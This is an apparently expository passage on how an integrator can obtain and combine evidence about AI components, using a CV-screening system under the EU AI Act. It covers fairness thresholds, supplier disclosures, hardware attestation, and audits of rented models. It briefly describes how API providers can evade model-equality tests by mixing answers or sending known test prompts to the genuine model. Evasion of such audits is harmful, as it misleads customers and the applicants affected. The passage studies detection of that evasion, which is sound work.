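The European Commission could fill gaps by writing "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Codes of practice are no substitute, because a model firm that follows the EU code for general-purpose models gains no presumption of conformity for itself or the integrator. The recitals to the amending act confirm this.

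### A private scheme based on tests

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how a product behaves. The first full version, released in December 2024, tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret so developers cannot train on them. Other models evaluate the answers, and the chatbot receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

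An "Excellent" grade requires fewer than 0.1% of answers to break the rules. The lower grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference built from other models. "Good", for instance, means the chatbot gave roughly as many bad answers as the reference. The same chatbot could therefore receive a lower grade when the reference improves.

Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a grade of this kind is evidence about behaviour, but it does not answer the employer's question. The test consists of single prompts to a general chatbot, and none of the 12 categories concerns whether a system scores men's and women's CVs alike. If the model firm has a "Very Good" grade, the integrator can reasonably worry less about abusive text in the written reasons for a recommendation, but it learns nothing about the gap between men's and women's scores.

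### Why general standards leave the thresholds open

The EU standards in the table apply to all kinds of high-risk AI, from exam marking to border control. They can require a provider to measure accuracy and document the result, but they cannot sensibly set one acceptable error rate for all these uses. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* gives the example of a miss rate that would be tolerable in content moderation but unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

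General standards create a problem for the Commission's reviewers. Their checklist, which the European Commission describes in its reply, includes the criteria that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests should be reproducible. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, one of its main complaints was about the level of detail in the technical requirements. Any number in a general standard would be wrong for many products, but without one the provider has to choose, which comes close to what the checklist is meant to prevent.

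*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, by Bisconti and Galisai, proposes supplementing a general standard with sector profiles. The general standard would define families of tests and mark where a profile adds the figures. A profile for AI in hospital triage could take the general robustness test and add the minimum share of sick patients the system must detect, for stated levels of illness in the population. A profile for railways could use the same test with different figures, so laboratories would need only one set of tools and skills.

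A recruitment profile could similarly settle which measure of fairness to use, how many CVs to test and what gap is too large. The proposal is well argued but untested. Hospitals and railways can take the figures from their regulators and decades of safety practice, but recruitment has much less of either. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that sector authorities and digital authorities may each assume the other is checking something, as the integrator and the employer did with the quarterly comparison.

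They also suggest defining reproducibility by whether a measured property, such as the gap, stays stable when the tester repeats the run or makes small, controlled changes. A standard can require this stability, but requiring identical outputs would be pointless because a language model can give different answers to the same CV. The laboratory would report how much the property varied.

### Six parts of a checkable requirement

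Until a recruitment profile exists, the integrator and the employer have to agree on their own requirement. No evidence could settle whether a system meets the requirement "The system shall be fair to women", even though it correctly uses "shall", which marks a requirement in European standards ("should" marks only a recommendation). A checkable version has six parts.

The existing 3-point promise covers pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex. Suppose the employer also wants a requirement that covers real applicants during a three-month trial in one region.

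| Part | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Women are not recommended much less often than men | The integrator reports overall accuracy as evidence of fairness |
| Measure | Women's recommendation rate divided by men's | One company reports a ratio and the other a difference |
| Population | All external applicants for warehouse jobs in the region, January to March, with CVs in English | Someone drops awkward cases from the count |
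| Conditions | The versions and settings in the system description; results recorded before a recruiter reads the CV | Recruiters' corrections hide the system's errors |
| Threshold | 0.8 | Each company picks a number after seeing the result |
| Decision rule | The lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 0.8 | Both companies claim that the same result supports them |

The choice of measure can reverse the result. If a system recommends 3% of men and 2% of women for a popular office job, the difference is 1 percentage point, which sounds small. The ratio is 0.67, so women are a third less likely than men to be recommended. A ratio is more informative when few applicants succeed, but a difference is easier to turn into a number of people, in this case 10 fewer women recommended per 1,000 than at the men's rate.

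The population needs equal care because suppliers can affect it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the system recommends 300 of the men and 250 of the women, a ratio of 0.83. The output filter blocked the results of 10 men and 50 women, perhaps because the written reasons mentioned family more often for women. If the integrator leaves blocked results out of the count, the rates become 300 out of 990 and 250 out of 950, and the ratio rises to 0.87. The system then appears fairer because the filter blocked more women's results. The requirement should therefore count applicants whose results were blocked as not recommended.

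### One result and two verdicts

With blocked results included, the ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.30, or 0.83. That is above the threshold of 0.8, but another 2,000 applicants would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is about −0.18. Its standard error is the square root of 1/250 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000, or about 0.073. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.96.

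The estimate meets the threshold, but the lower end of the interval does not. If the requirement contained only the threshold, the integrator could claim to have met it, and the employer could reply that the evidence was compatible with a ratio of 0.72. Both would be right, so the companies need to agree on the decision rule before they see the data.

Each rule produces a different kind of mistake. The table below gives the system's approximate chances of passing with 1,000 applicants in each group, when it recommends 30% of men in the long run. The table considers only a disadvantage to women, and a complete requirement would also limit any disadvantage to men.

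| True long-run ratio | Passes if the estimate must reach 0.8 | Passes if the lower end must reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no difference) | More than 99% | 90% |
| 0.83 | 71% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 20% | Less than 1% |

Under the first rule, a system whose true ratio is 0.75 passes one time in five. If the integrator may repeat the trial until the system passes, the chance of a pass within five attempts is about two in three. The second rule almost always fails such a system, but it also fails one in ten systems that treat the groups identically and nearly all systems with a true ratio of 0.83. Most of the uncertainty therefore falls on applicants under the first rule and on the integrator under the second.

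More data would reduce both kinds of mistake. With a true ratio of 0.83, the integrator would need about 25,000 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of passing the stricter rule. The supermarket chain gets 200,000 applications a year and could supply them, but a firm with 300 applicants a year would have to accept a weaker rule or rely on tests with paired CVs. The companies could also agree on a third verdict, "not shown", for when the interval includes the threshold. They could specify how much more data they will collect in that case and what happens to the system in the meantime.

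If the companies want to know only how the system treated those 2,000 people, sampling error is irrelevant, and the answer is that it recommended women at 0.83 times the rate for men. The interval matters when they use the trial to predict how the system will treat later applicants. It then also assumes that later applicants resemble those in the trial, which may not be true in another region or season.

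The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in guidelines in 1978. Under the rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Smaller differences can count too if they are statistically and practically significant. The trial result might qualify, since its whole interval lies below 1.

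The four-fifths rule is not part of EU law, which sets no fixed ratio for indirect discrimination. An employer can justify a practice that disadvantages women if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A ratio of 0.75 might have a lawful explanation, such as a forklift licence that the job requires, while an employer might struggle to justify a ratio of 0.85. The integrator may adopt 0.8 as a contractual limit but should not describe a pass as proof that the system is lawful.

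### How much risk is acceptable

A threshold below 1 allows some disadvantage to remain. Article 9 of the AI Act permits this in principle, because it requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but it does not give a figure.

One view is that no discrimination is acceptable. A woman whom the system rejects because of her sex has been wronged, even if the average ratio was 0.83. Discrimination law protects individuals, and a company normally cannot excuse treating one applicant unfairly by pointing out that it treated others well. A provider may also treat a tolerance of 0.8 as a target and stop improving its system at 0.81.

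The opposing view is that the system should be compared with what would happen without it. Suppose that, before the supermarket chain bought the system, its recruiters picked 30% of men and 21% of women, a ratio of 0.70. With the system, 25% of women get a recommendation, or 40 more in every 1,000. An employer that insisted on a perfect system would keep the old process, and those 40 women would not get interviews. Also, no finite test can show that a system never discriminates, so a rule of zero harm would either ban all such systems or go unenforced.

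The comparison is reasonable, but its result depends heavily on which alternative the system is compared with. Recruiters with a structured scoring sheet might reach 0.90, and the system would then look worse than a cheap improvement to the old process. Few employers have good records of how fairly their recruiters chose candidates before the system was introduced. The system may also harm different people from those the recruiters overlooked, which can't be seen in an average. If many employers buy the same product, someone could miss out on interviews at all of them because of one odd feature of their CV, whereas recruiters at different companies tend to make different mistakes.

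EU lawmakers have accepted less than perfection even for an outcome they wanted to ban. In 2026 the EU prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. For systems not intended for this, the ban applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This suggests that EU law seldom makes zero occurrences the test of compliance, even though that is often the goal.

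A sensible requirement for the CV system would probably use both ideas. It could set a firm limit that applies however well or badly the old process performed, require the system to do at least as well as the best practical alternative, and oblige the integrator to investigate any clear difference even when the system meets the limit. The firm limit protects applicants if the old process was very bad, and the comparison with alternatives prevents the integrator from using the limit as a reason to stop improving the system.

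### Who makes these choices

The choice between the two decision rules above determines whether applicants or the integrator suffers more from uncertainty. Standards committees face many choices of this kind. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but the Commission's request means that they must make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's notice *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

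Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the drafting of harmonised standards. It cited two cases in which the EU's Court of Justice had treated such standards as part of EU law (*James Elliott Construction*, 2016) and found an overriding public interest in access to them (*Public.Resource.Org*, 2024). The group argued that the drafting should therefore be open too, with the minutes, the experts' employers and any consultants' clients made public. It also said that large technology companies dominated the work.

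In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely. It issues the request, sends observers to meetings and reviews the result before citing it. After citation, member states and the European Parliament can object. But the Commission called standardisation a private, market-driven activity and said it had no power to interfere with the technical content. It also argued that drafts have no legal effect, so the court's reasoning about access does not apply to them. Publishing preparatory documents, it added, would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

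In response to the charge of corporate domination, the Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. The results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. A small-business association also leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This is real evidence against the charge, but outsiders cannot easily check it because the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing them. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A count of experts also does not show who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for civil society groups to contribute.

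An April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). The Ombudsman still asked the Commission for more transparency around the development of the standards, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates. The outcome therefore supports the Commission on whether it met its duties, but at least partly supports the complainant's view that the process is not open enough.

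The rules may change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the think tank OpenForum Europe).

The Commission's distinction between legal aims and technical content is hard to apply to a number such as 0.8, which is both. If the standard leaves the number out, the choice is still political, but it moves from a committee with public enquiries and outside observers to a contract between an integrator and an employer, where no one represents the applicants. The two companies can at least record who chose the threshold and the decision rule, which alternatives they considered and whom they consulted, such as the employer's works council or an equality body. An assessor can check that the companies chose 0.8 before the trial and that their reasons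 fit the system they are using, but she cannot verify that it was the right number.

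## Getting evidence about components from their suppliers

Once the integrator and the employer agree on a requirement, the integrator has to show that its system meets it, and its suppliers hold much of the evidence. The model firm knows how it tested its model and the filter firm knows which phrases its filter tends to miss, but they might not tell the integrator everything.

| Supplier | What the integrator needs | What it can check itself | What it has to take on trust |
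|---|---|---|---|
| Model firm | Test results, with the release and instructions used; known weaknesses | How the model scores the integrator's own CVs | What the training data contained; which release answers each request |
| Filter firm | The share of forbidden mentions the filter catches and the share of harmless text it blocks | Both shares, on its own texts | Whether the firm has changed the software behind the filter |
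| Database firm | The sources and age of the entries | A sample of entries | How the firm decides which jobs to leave out |
| Volunteers who write the file converter | The code and a list of known faults | Nearly everything | Very little, but nobody has to answer its questions |

Suppose the model firm reports a gap of half a percentage point on a hiring test, but doesn't say which release it tested, when, or with what instructions. The integrator can't tell whether the result applies to the 3 March release named in its system description.

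### Yoo's case for standards between suppliers

In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (2026), the legal scholar Christopher Yoo explains why companies that build a system together need standards for what they owe one another. The "stack" is the chain of data providers, model developers, fine-tuners and deployers behind a product. Yoo draws on modularity research, which studies how separate companies can make parts that work together.

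A standard can specify which company performs which function. It can also define the interfaces, meaning the form in which data pass from one part to the next and how each part will behave in a given situation. For example, an empty reply from the filter could mean that it found nothing to block or that it has crashed, and the integrator's software has to distinguish the two cases. Standards also make validation possible. Yoo argues that unless the companies are willing to trust one another blindly, each must be able to verify that the others' services perform as expected, and a standard defines the expected performance. The only alternative he sees is for one company to supply the entire system.

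He proposes that an AI standard should contain five things:

- Performance requirements, which will probably differ between industries. Yoo's example is a standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE. It covers seven common driving scenarios and lists 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and six that only real-world use can demonstrate.
- Disclosures about training data, including their sources, accuracy, age and range, and how much of them is synthetic (generated by software). Buyers also need to know about correlations that let a model use a permitted feature as a substitute for a forbidden one, and whether the past is still a good guide. Zillow, a property company, lost over $1 billion on an algorithm for buying houses when the market changed during the pandemic.
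- Validation methods, because any set of tests covers a limited number of situations and the buyer needs to know which ones.
- Protection against attacks, such as poisoned training data or prompts designed to make a model misbehave.
- The level of risk the supplier considers acceptable, measured against the real alternative and not against perfection. A model that is 99.999% accurate would still make about two mistakes a year on the supermarket chain's 200,000 applications.

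Yoo presents this as an initial framework. He prefers voluntary standards, though he accepts that they can lead to a race to the bottom or come under industry control. The items on data and validation would help the integrator most, because it can't discover those facts by testing. But the list includes no way to show that the component in use is the one the supplier tested.

### Whether liability makes the final seller check

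Yoo also thinks the companies in the chain partly police themselves. The company that sells the final product bears the most liability, which he says gives it "high-powered incentives" not to sell badly designed or biased products. This is plausible when faults are easy to see. If the CV system kept crashing, the employer would soon want a refund, and the integrator would press its suppliers for an explanation.

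Bias in hiring is much harder to see. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the filter has a fault that would cost the integrator €500,000 in claims and lost business if it came to light. If such faults always came to light, the expected loss would be €50,000, and the integrator should be willing to pay up to that amount for a check certain to find the fault. If only one in five comes to light, the expected loss is €10,000, and a €20,000 check is no longer worth buying, although the fault does the same harm to applicants.

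Even a strong incentive does not give the integrator access. The model firm could refuse an offer of €50,000 to inspect its training data. Liability would then lead the integrator to test the model from outside, buy insurance or raise its prices, but only testing would provide evidence about the model. The integrator could also switch to a more open supplier if one offered a comparable model, but losing one customer might matter little to a model firm that has thousands.

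Yoo relies on liability but also wants suppliers to disclose more. Liability gives the integrator a good reason to read those disclosures. But if disclosure is voluntary, the supplier decides whether to disclose, and it bears less of the liability.

### What the AI Act makes model developers hand over

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their AI systems. The law firm Steptoe (2024) explains that this documentation must give the companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their obligations under the Act. The documentation must also contain at least the items in Annex XII.

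*Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, on ai-act-law.eu, begins with a general description of the model. This includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. Other items include the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

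The list doesn't include test results. Under Article 53(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the developer must document its testing and evaluation results and provide them on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities. That paragraph doesn't give the integrator a right to request them.

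It could still argue that the general duty in Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to see a particular result because it can't understand the model's limitations without that result. It is unclear how far this argument extends, because the same provision protects trade secrets and confidential business information. According to the law firm Kennedys, developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must give companies that build on their models sufficient information within 14 days of a request, subject to confidentiality safeguards.

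Article 53 gives the integrator no right to inspect the model or its training data, and it doesn't require the developer to test for bias in hiring. It doesn't cover the skills database, and it covers the filter only if the filter is itself a general-purpose model. If the filter firm rents a model from a fourth company, that company would have to give its documentation to the filter firm but not to the integrator. The integrator has to obtain the remaining evidence through its Article 25 agreements.

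### Assumptions of use

A supplier's evidence also depends on conditions that the supplier doesn't control. Car makers know this problem well because they buy chips, sensors and software whose developers didn't know which car would use them. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

The supplier of such a part writes down its assumptions about how a car will use the part and what safety requirements the car will place on it. It develops and tests the part under those assumptions, then delivers them with the evidence. The car maker compares each assumption with its own design. For example, if a chip maker assumed that a separate circuit would restart the chip within 10 milliseconds of a fault, but the car has no such circuit, the chip maker's evidence doesn't cover that car. The car maker can add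 the circuit, have the chip changed, or show that the difference does no harm.

An assumption of use is a condition of this kind: the supplier's evidence depends on it, and the buyer has to satisfy it. Suppose the filter firm reports that version 4.2 of its filter catches 98% of texts that mention sex, age, family or health. That figure, and the integrator's reliance on it, might depend on three assumptions:

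| Assumption | How the integrator can check it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasons are in English and no longer than 2,000 characters | Measure the language and length of every text, and send the exceptions to a recruiter | The filter misses mentions in other languages or near the end of a long text |
| The filter sees the final text, and nothing reaches a recruiter without its approval | Switch the filter off during a test and see whether any text gets through | Texts go out unchecked whenever the filter is overloaded |
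| Something other than the filter stops the four subjects from affecting the score | Compare scores for CVs that differ only in signs of sex, age, family or health | The model marks a mother down and gives a harmless reason, which the filter approves |

If 4,000 texts a year mention one of the four subjects, the filter should miss about 80. Suppose the model starts to write longer reasons, so that in a quarter of those texts the only mention comes after the first 2,000 characters, which are all the filter checks. It then misses all 1,000 of those texts and 2% of the other 3,000, or 1,060 in total, even though the filter firm's 98% is still correct for its own test.

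The assumption about scores is probably the easiest to overlook. A filter can prevent recruiters from reading that an applicant is pregnant, but it can't undo the effect of her pregnancy on her score. Someone who saw only the approved texts might think the system was fair.

Any list of assumptions for an AI component is likely to be incomplete, because nobody can foresee every feature of a text that might matter. A missing assumption may become apparent when the component does well in the supplier's tests but badly in the integrator's.

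### Signed files and attested hardware

Even good evidence is of little use if it concerns a different component from the one the integrator uses. An integrator can easily check a file that it downloads, such as the converter or an open-weight model. The developer computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The integrator computes the digest again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the digests match and the signature is valid, the file is the one the key's owner signed, provided nobody has stolen the key. This doesn't prove that the file is the one tested unless the test report gives the same digest.

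An integrator that rents a model never receives the model file. The model's supplier could send a signed receipt with every answer, naming the release that produced it. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that such a receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

Hardware-backed attestation gives stronger evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator can't secretly alter what runs there. The hardware computes digests of the software and the model in that area and signs them with a key from the chip maker. If the model firm's test report contains the same digests, the integrator can link the running model to the tested one without seeing its parameters.

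*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which this protection slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters only slightly. Running on one Nvidia H100 chip, the protected model produced 3% less text per second when it handled 64 requests at once, and 15% less when it handled one.

The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of taking the model firm's word. Song notes that this includes trusting the chip maker's keys and built-in software, and that the method doesn't extend to some AI chips, such as TPUs and Trainium. The model firm also has to offer the service. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders need open-source software around the model and a way to verify the model's digest, or they won't know what to compare the signed digests with.

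### Statistical tests of a rented model

Without the provider's cooperation, a customer can study only the answers it gets through the API, the connection its software uses to send requests to the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced an influential early test based on such answers, to find out whether companies that rented out Meta's open Llama models had changed them.

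The test sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, which gives two sets of answers. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word) or the same character. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from one set should resemble an answer from the other as closely as it resembles answers from its own set. The test statistic is

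average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

For identical models it should be close to zero. To see how large it can get by chance, Gao and colleagues computed it 1,000 times with both sets drawn from the trusted copy.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

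In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each endpoint serving one model, and flagged 11 because their answers differed from those of Meta's published model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test did not show whether the cause was quantisation, a wrong setting or another model. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers published their code so that others could repeat the test.

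Later work examined providers that try to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the quantised model, Gao's test flagged the mixture about as often as it would wrongly flag the original model alone. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this evasion harder by using natural queries and only one API call per prompt.

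Customers can check much more closely if they have a copy of the model and some help from the provider. A language model normally picks each token partly at random. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the checker used the same random seed, the number that determines those choices. More than 98% of the tokens then matched, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a heavily quantised model from the original almost perfectly.

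Karvonen and colleagues also describe honest mistakes, such as a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The integrator can therefore receive the right model and still not get the behaviour the developer tested.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that substitution is common among some unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprinting test, which compares answers to selected questions with the typical answers of many models. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score 45% and 43% on a set of hard science questions but 14% and 3% on competition mathematics, so a buyer who tried only the science questions might not have noticed the difference.

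The researchers also set up their own endpoints, some with substituted models, to measure how often each method was wrong. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutions and Gao's test missed 19%. They warn that passing Gao's test doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which are services that pass requests on to several developers' models. The researchers' software attributed 97% of the answers from the official GPT-5 service to GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. The study concerns intermediaries, so it is not evidence that developers swap their own models.

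Honest providers also differ, for example in how much randomness they allow or in the hidden instructions they add. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted two older tests, including Gao's, to tolerate such differences. Limited to 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that sent 10% of its short-answer requests to another model.

Their own test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It corrects for differences that affect all the answers, then counts the answers that still look odd. For the main substitutes, it detected the same 10% between 33% and 100% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 honest endpoints. But it almost never detected one deployment of the claimed model's previous release when the answers were long.

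The integrator can't use this test, which requires a copy of the model, because the model firm doesn't release one. It can save a set of the model's answers on the day of the assessment and compare later answers with them, which may reveal a change. This can't show that the assessed model was the one in the firm's test report, and it may miss a partial substitution. If the firm sent one request in ten to a cheaper model, 20,000 applicants a year would get their scores from a model nobody had assessed.

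Cryptographic proofs may eventually solve this problem for closed models. In Song's design, the provider publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed digest of the model and its settings. It then produces a proof for each answer, which anyone can check without seeing the model. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Song has not yet shown that this faster version of the method keeps the model secret. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proofs take more than six times as much computation. As with attestation, someone still has to show that the committed model is the one the firm tested.

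### When a supplier refuses

Suppliers can have good reasons to keep evidence to themselves. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces the company to give up trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. Security is another reason. Yoo wants suppliers to explain how they protect a model against attacks, but he acknowledges that the explanation can also help attackers. Similarly, the filter firm might not want to publish a list of phrases its filter misses.

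Even when a supplier has a good reason to withhold evidence, the integrator still needs some. One substitute is confidential review, in which an independent reviewer examines the supplier's records and discloses only her conclusions. The integrator should learn what question she answered, for which release, and which records she requested but didn't receive. A statement like "We reviewed the model's fairness and found no concerns" doesn't contain enough detail to support any requirement. The integrator should also be more cautious if the supplier chose and paid the reviewer.

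The integrator can also run its own tests. If it sends the filter 300 varied texts that mention family and the filter blocks them all, the miss rate for such texts is probably below 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit). This may be better evidence than the filter firm's own figure, because the integrator can use texts from its own system. But such tests can't show what a model's training data contained, and a supplier's terms of service may restrict them.

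If neither substitute works, the integrator can make a narrower claim, like a carve-out in a SOC 2 report. "Nobody keeps applicants' CVs for more than 30 days" might become "The integrator deletes CVs within 30 days. The model firm has promised to do the same, but nobody has checked." The employer can then decide whether a promise is enough. Where the AI Act requires the evidence, a narrower claim won't be sufficient, and the integrator may have to find another model.

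## Combining evidence about parts into a claim about the whole system

Suppose every supplier cooperates, and the integrator has sound evidence about the model, the filter, the skills database and the file converter. It still can't conclude that the CV system meets its requirements, because these concern what the parts do together. To get from the parts to the whole, it needs three premises:

- Guarantees: each part does what its supplier promises, as long as the supplier's assumptions of use hold.
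- Fit: the other parts and the setting make those assumptions hold.
- Sufficiency: if all the parts keep their promises in that setting, the system meets the requirement.

The system meets its requirement if three premises are true, the setting is as described, and the parts don't rely on one another in a circle. The first premise is that each part meets its guarantee when its assumptions hold. The second is that the description of the setting and the other parts' guarantees together imply those assumptions. The third is that the description of the setting and all the parts' guarantees together imply the system's requirement.

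Two suppliers can make reasonable promises that each depend on the other. Suppose the filter firm promises an answer within a second if it receives at most 20 texts a minute. The integrator promises that its software will send at most 20 texts a minute if the filter answers within a second, but the software resends any text that gets no answer in time. After a brief network fault, the software resends its texts, the extra load slows the filter, and the late answers cause more resending. Neither promise has been broken, because the condition attached to each no longer holds. The integrator can break the circle by limiting its software to 20 texts a minute whatever the filter does.

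### How each premise fails

A guarantee fails when a supplier's result is wrong even under the supplier's own conditions, for example because the filter firm tested its filter on the same texts it had used to tune it. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small conventional program behaves correctly for every input, but for a language model they usually have only tests on a sample of inputs. The guarantee is then a rate of correct behavior, and a rate measured on one kind of text may not apply to another.

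Parts don't fit together when one doesn't give another what it needs. Nancy Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes how NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. A file used by ground software gave thruster data in English units, but the models that calculated the spacecraft's path needed metric units. The orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low.

A failure of sufficiency is harder to notice because every part can pass its tests. Suppose an applicant uploads a photograph of a printed CV. The converter finds no text and returns an empty page, as documented. The model gives the empty page a score of 5, which is reasonable for a CV with no experience on it, and the software rejects every score below 70. The applicant loses her chance of an interview because nobody wrote a requirement to send unreadable CVs to a recruiter.

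### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander went silent, as planned, before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The laboratory that managed the mission set out the probable cause in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, and the software had to shut down the engines almost immediately after touchdown so that the lander wouldn't tip over. JPL reconstructed the following sequence:

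1. The legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute, about a minute before it reached an altitude of 40 metres. The jolt could make a sensor signal a touchdown for 5 to 33 milliseconds.
2. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds. It treated two signals in a row as a touchdown and stored that result.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "touchdown" position. The false signals had stopped long before, so the sensors passed, but the software didn't erase the stored touchdown.
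4. The software now had a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, so it shut down the engines. The lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

The legs unfolded correctly. The sensors gave a brief false signal, which was normal for them and which engineers had seen in a test in June 1997. The software apparently did what its written specification required. JPL nevertheless describes the software as not properly implemented, because the requirements for the whole lander did not allow it to use the sensor data until shortly before landing. Engineers left this requirement out of the software specification, and nobody tested for it because the tests followed that specification.

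The team had two good chances to find the fault. Programmers and engineers reviewed the touchdown software two weeks after the June 1997 test, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there. A year later, the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, which could have exposed the fault, but the sensors had been miswired because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check that the sensors worked, but they didn't unfold the legs again.

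JPL had little doubt about this cause, though it could not rule out others because the lander sent no data during its descent. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander under Martian conditions, and each time at least one sensor gave a long enough false signal.

Leveson studied this loss and four other spacecraft accidents. She found that in most cases the components had met their specifications but their combined behaviour was disastrous. She argues that accidents involving software usually come from interactions between components, so safety is a property of the whole system. A sensor that gives a false signal for 20 milliseconds is harmless in a lander whose software ignores the signal, so testing the sensor alone cannot show whether it is safe.

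Evidence about components is still useful. According to JPL, a test of the software on its own would have caught the fault if the specification had required protection against false signals. Testing the part would have been enough if someone had correctly worked out what the whole lander needed from it. Working out what a system needs from a language model is harder. Engineers could measure the length of the sensor's false signal in milliseconds, but nobody can list all the ways a model's text might affect the next component.

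### When the filter misses this model's mistakes

Suppose the integrator has also promised that written reasons mentioning sex, age, family or health will reach a recruiter in no more than 0.2% of applications. The model mentions one of these subjects in 2% of cases, or 4,000 times a year. The filter firm has added harder texts to its test and now reports that the filter catches 95% of such mentions, down from 98%. The integrator therefore calculates

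0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

That would be 200 applications a year, half the limit. But the calculation needs the share of this model's forbidden texts that the filter misses, whereas the filter firm measured the share it missed in its own test. If the filter catches only 60% of the model's actual failures, the result is

0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The system then lets through 1,600 forbidden texts a year, eight times the prediction and four times the limit.

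This can happen without anyone making a false statement. Suppose the filter catches every plain mention of family, such as "she has two children", but only half of the veiled ones, such as "may be less flexible in the evenings". The integrator instructs the model not to mention family, and this works well against plain mentions, so most of the mentions that remain are veiled.

| Texts | Plain mentions | Veiled mentions | Caught |
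|---|---|---|---|
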